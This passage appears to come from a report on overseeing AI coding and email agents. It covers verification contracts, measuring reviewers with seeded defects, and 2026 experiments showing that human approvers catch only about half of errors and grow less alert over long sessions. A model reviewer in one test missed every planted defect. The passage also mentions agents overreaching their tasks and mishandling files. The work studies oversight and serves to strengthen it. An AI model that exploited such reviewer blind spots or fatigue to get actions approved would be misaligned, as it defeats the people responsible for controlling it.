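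Sion and April propose a similar arrangement for software that agents write. Before the builder starts, a person approves a "verification contract", which lists the claims that must hold for each requirement and the evidence each claim needs. Unclear points stay in the contract as open questions. The reviewer later receives a report with the status of each requirement, the methods used to verify it and what remains unverified. The report has no overall score, because there is no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence. A person then decides whether to release the software. Sion and April did not test whether such reports lead to better decisions.

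A human reviewer can have three kinds of independence from the builder, adapted from a standard for software verification. Technical independence means the reviewer works from the specification and the evidence, without relying on the builder's explanations. Managerial independence means the builder can't appoint, instruct or dismiss the reviewer. Incentive independence means the reviewer gains nothing from a favourable verdict. A reviewer who starts repairing the control loses some of this independence, because the next review will cover their own work.

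The reviewer should record the reasons for each verdict, including the evidence used and any remaining doubts. Farrag and Saber point out that an approval alone shows only that someone with authority approved, not what that person understood.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded defects

One way to measure a reviewer's error rate is to plant known defects in the material and count how many the reviewer finds. The material also needs items without defects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would find every planted defect. Reviewers can know that some items are tests, as long as they don't know which. If the test items are requests for approval, approving one must not have a real effect.

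Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment of this kind. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run the command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent.

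Seeded defects can also help estimate how many genuine defects a reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer of approval records finds 15 of 20 seeded defects and also six genuine ones. The detection rate is 75 per cent, so the estimated number of genuine defects is 6 / 0.75 = 8, and the reviewer missed an estimated two. With only 20 seeded defects, the true detection rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent.

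The estimate also assumes that the planted defects are as hard to find as the genuine ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered a program with a silent defect, meaning one that the checks provided with the task didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 75 per cent of these defects in one task but only 8 per cent in another. An organisation that plants only obvious defects will therefore overestimate how reliable its reviewers are.

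### Agreement between reviewers

If nobody knows the correct answers, two reviewers can judge the same items separately and compare their verdicts. The percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when nearly all verdicts are the same. Users of Claude Code, for example, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Two people who approved 97 per cent of prompts at random would agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94 per cent of them, without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

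κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the two random approvers both are 0.94, so kappa is zero.

Low agreement often means a criterion is unclear, and rewriting it may help more than training the reviewers. High agreement shows that reviewers apply the criteria consistently, but they may still miss the same defects.

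### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

If two reviewers search the same material separately, their results can also provide an estimate of how many defects neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12 defects, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If the second reviewer's 10 defects are two thirds of the total, there are 15 defects. In general,

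*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and *m* is the number they have in common. Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different defects, so an estimated one remains.

The method assumes that the reviewers find defects independently, so a defect that one reviewer finds is as likely as any other to be found by the second. This assumption often fails because some defects are harder for everyone to find. If the material contained ten more defects that neither reviewer could recognise, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 8, and the estimate would still be 15.

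Anthropic's figures can be used to test the assumption because the true total is known. Anthropic also ran auto mode, its automated check, on the 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them and the testers refused 143, with 137 caught by both. The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. Together, auto mode and the testers caught 943, so the formula implies that both missed about 35, but they actually missed 110. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

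Keeping reviewers apart doesn't remove this problem. Sion and April cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independently developed programs still failed in correlated ways.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the mail tool and the other on the folder reader, they will find few of the same defects. If they find 12 and 10 defects with only one in common, the formula gives a total of 120. A high estimate is still a good reason to keep looking. Shared blind spots are more dangerous because they lower the estimate and make the remaining risk look small, so a low estimate is only weak evidence that the reviewers have found nearly everything.

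### How well people review agents' work

Several experiments from 2026 measured how well people supervise agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group had to approve or refuse every action.

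In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. Volunteers could recognise some violations only from earlier steps. For example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a report that contains raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four displays, which ranged from a short description of the action to a display that connected the action with the earlier steps and the user's restriction.

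Two other experiments tested how well people review finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to each judge eight answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to each judge ten test assertions. An assertion is a condition that a program's output must meet, so this experiment is relevant to whether people can review a test design.

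| What people reviewed | Wrong items caught | Correct items accepted | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in a coding session | 14% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Everyday actions, each needing approval | 60% | 94% | About 8 seconds |
| Requests with a short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Requests connected with earlier steps | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |
| Programs with silent defects | 39% | Not reported | 11 minutes if caught, 6 if missed |
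| Answers from a web-browsing agent | 54% | 96% | About 4 minutes |
| Test assertions | 49% | 74% | Up to 6 minutes |

In most of these experiments, people caught between about 40 and 60 per cent of the errors, a little more than the 37 per cent of altered records that the human panel in *Hearsay* noticed. They were much better at accepting correct work. If 10 of 100 test assertions are wrong, reviewers with the rates in the last row would accept about 67 correct assertions and five wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions among those accepted would be 7 per cent, down only from 10 per cent before review, and most of the rejected assertions would be correct.

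In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer forbidden requests when the display gave more information, but they also took longer and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. They approved 55 per cent of forbidden requests with the short description, 43 per cent when the display added the exact details of the tool call, and about 33 per cent when it also added the user's restriction and the history of earlier steps. Connecting these facts on the screen may have reduced approvals of forbidden requests further, but with 20 people per display the difference could be due to chance.

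A clearer display of an agent's work doesn't always help reviewers catch its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a standard record of the agent's steps with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the standard record and 4.8 with the new display.

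Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the other experiments too. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study were about as confident when judging incorrect assertions as when judging correct ones. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left a silent defect in place in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Visible effort also doesn't show that a review was effective. Participants did more than the mandatory check in 65 of the 71 programs with silent defects, but their checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35. An organisation should therefore measure what its reviewers find rather than how many checks they run.

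### Automation bias and the limits of the experiments

These results resemble older findings on automation bias, which means relying too much on automated output and discounting contrary information. Researchers first studied it in areas such as aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems that the system didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. One remedy with some support is to have people record their own decision before they see the system's.

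Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies but not in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their work. Three of the nine did the same and found much weaker effects. Many participants in the other six had little reason to check carefully. Anthropic's testers also worked on code that wasn't theirs, so the 13.6 per cent figure may be too low for developers protecting their own systems.

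Other features of the experiments could make people seem more reliable than they would be at work. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were forbidden, and people who see a violation once a month will probably be less alert.

Measured reliability also depends on what counts as an error. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people who judged every action approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Approving it counted as an error because the task didn't mention the call, but many people would welcome it. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

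### What happens when the number of approvals grows

Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session and don't track how any one person changed. Kaufman and colleagues limited their experiment to ten items because people in a pilot study lost attention after ten.

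Alertness can also fade after a success. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous program had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Employees would need about 460 hours a year to review the email agent's 50,000 external emails at 33 seconds each. If they approved forbidden emails at the same 24 per cent rate as volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' best display, about 480 of the 2,000 forbidden emails would still go out.

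Users often respond to the burden by switching approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough about the action's effect. Among 695 incidents, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counted 60 in which people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect.

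A company can send reviewers fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires and found that safety was highest when the system escalated only some of the risky actions. This was a simulation, so it shows that escalating too many actions can reduce safety, but not how many is too many for real employees.

Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions, however. Another group in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 such actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked 31 more without prompting anyone. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison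 isn't fully randomised, but it suggests that a company should turn firm decisions into rules instead of asking each time.

People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the low rejection rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. For the email agent, one well-explained request covering a set of documents for the auditor may get a better decision than 30 separate prompts.

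### When a language model is the reviewer

When there are too many items for people to review, an organisation can have a language model review them. The best argument for this is that people review so poorly at high volume. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. In a third group of Yan's experiment, a model first sorted the 18 actions, escalating all seven that went beyond the task and only three of the 11 necessary ones. People then approved the seven 46 per cent of the time.

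Both results have limits. Anthropic tested its own product and did not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the same experiment. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Yan's model sorted only a single scripted day.

A September 2026 test had the opposite result. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes a system that decides whether several agents have together completed a change to a computer network. The system collects observations from the routers into an evidence file, which must pass fixed rules and a review by a language model.

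The test of the model's contribution used six clean files and four altered versions of each. Every altered file had one visible defect that the system's rules did not cover, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each file three times without being told which were altered. A separate rule-based checker, written for these four kinds of defect before the test, judged the same files.

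| Reviewer | Clean files accepted | Altered files rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Rule-based checker | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

The models gave each file the same verdict every time and always agreed with each other, yet they missed every defect. Consistency and agreement between models therefore can't replace testing with seeded defects. The test also supports using programmed rules to check for known, exactly defined defects. For example, a program can correctly compare the time of a snapshot with the time of the last change on every file.

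The result doesn't show that rule-based review is better in general. The checker was likely to score perfectly because its rules matched the four kinds of planted defect, and it would miss a fifth kind. Both models were small, and the 24 altered files came from only six originals, so the test gives little information about stronger models or other evidence. No people took part. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reviewer's benefit is unproven, and that a fair test would need unfamiliar evidence that is open to interpretation.

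A reasonable division of work is to let rules decide everything that people have defined exactly, and use a model to search the rest for problems. The model should be able to block or escalate an action, but not to allow one that the rules have refused. People decide the escalated cases and review a random sample of the ones the model accepted.

The size of that sample should allow for human error. If people find no errors in *n* randomly chosen items, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/*n*, but only if they would notice every error. If they notice a share *d* of errors, the bound becomes

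*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*).

For 300 items and perfect reviewers, this is 1 per cent. If reviewers catch 39 per cent of errors, as participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did, it rises to about 2.6 per cent, and the company would need to review about 770 items to bring it back to 1 per cent.
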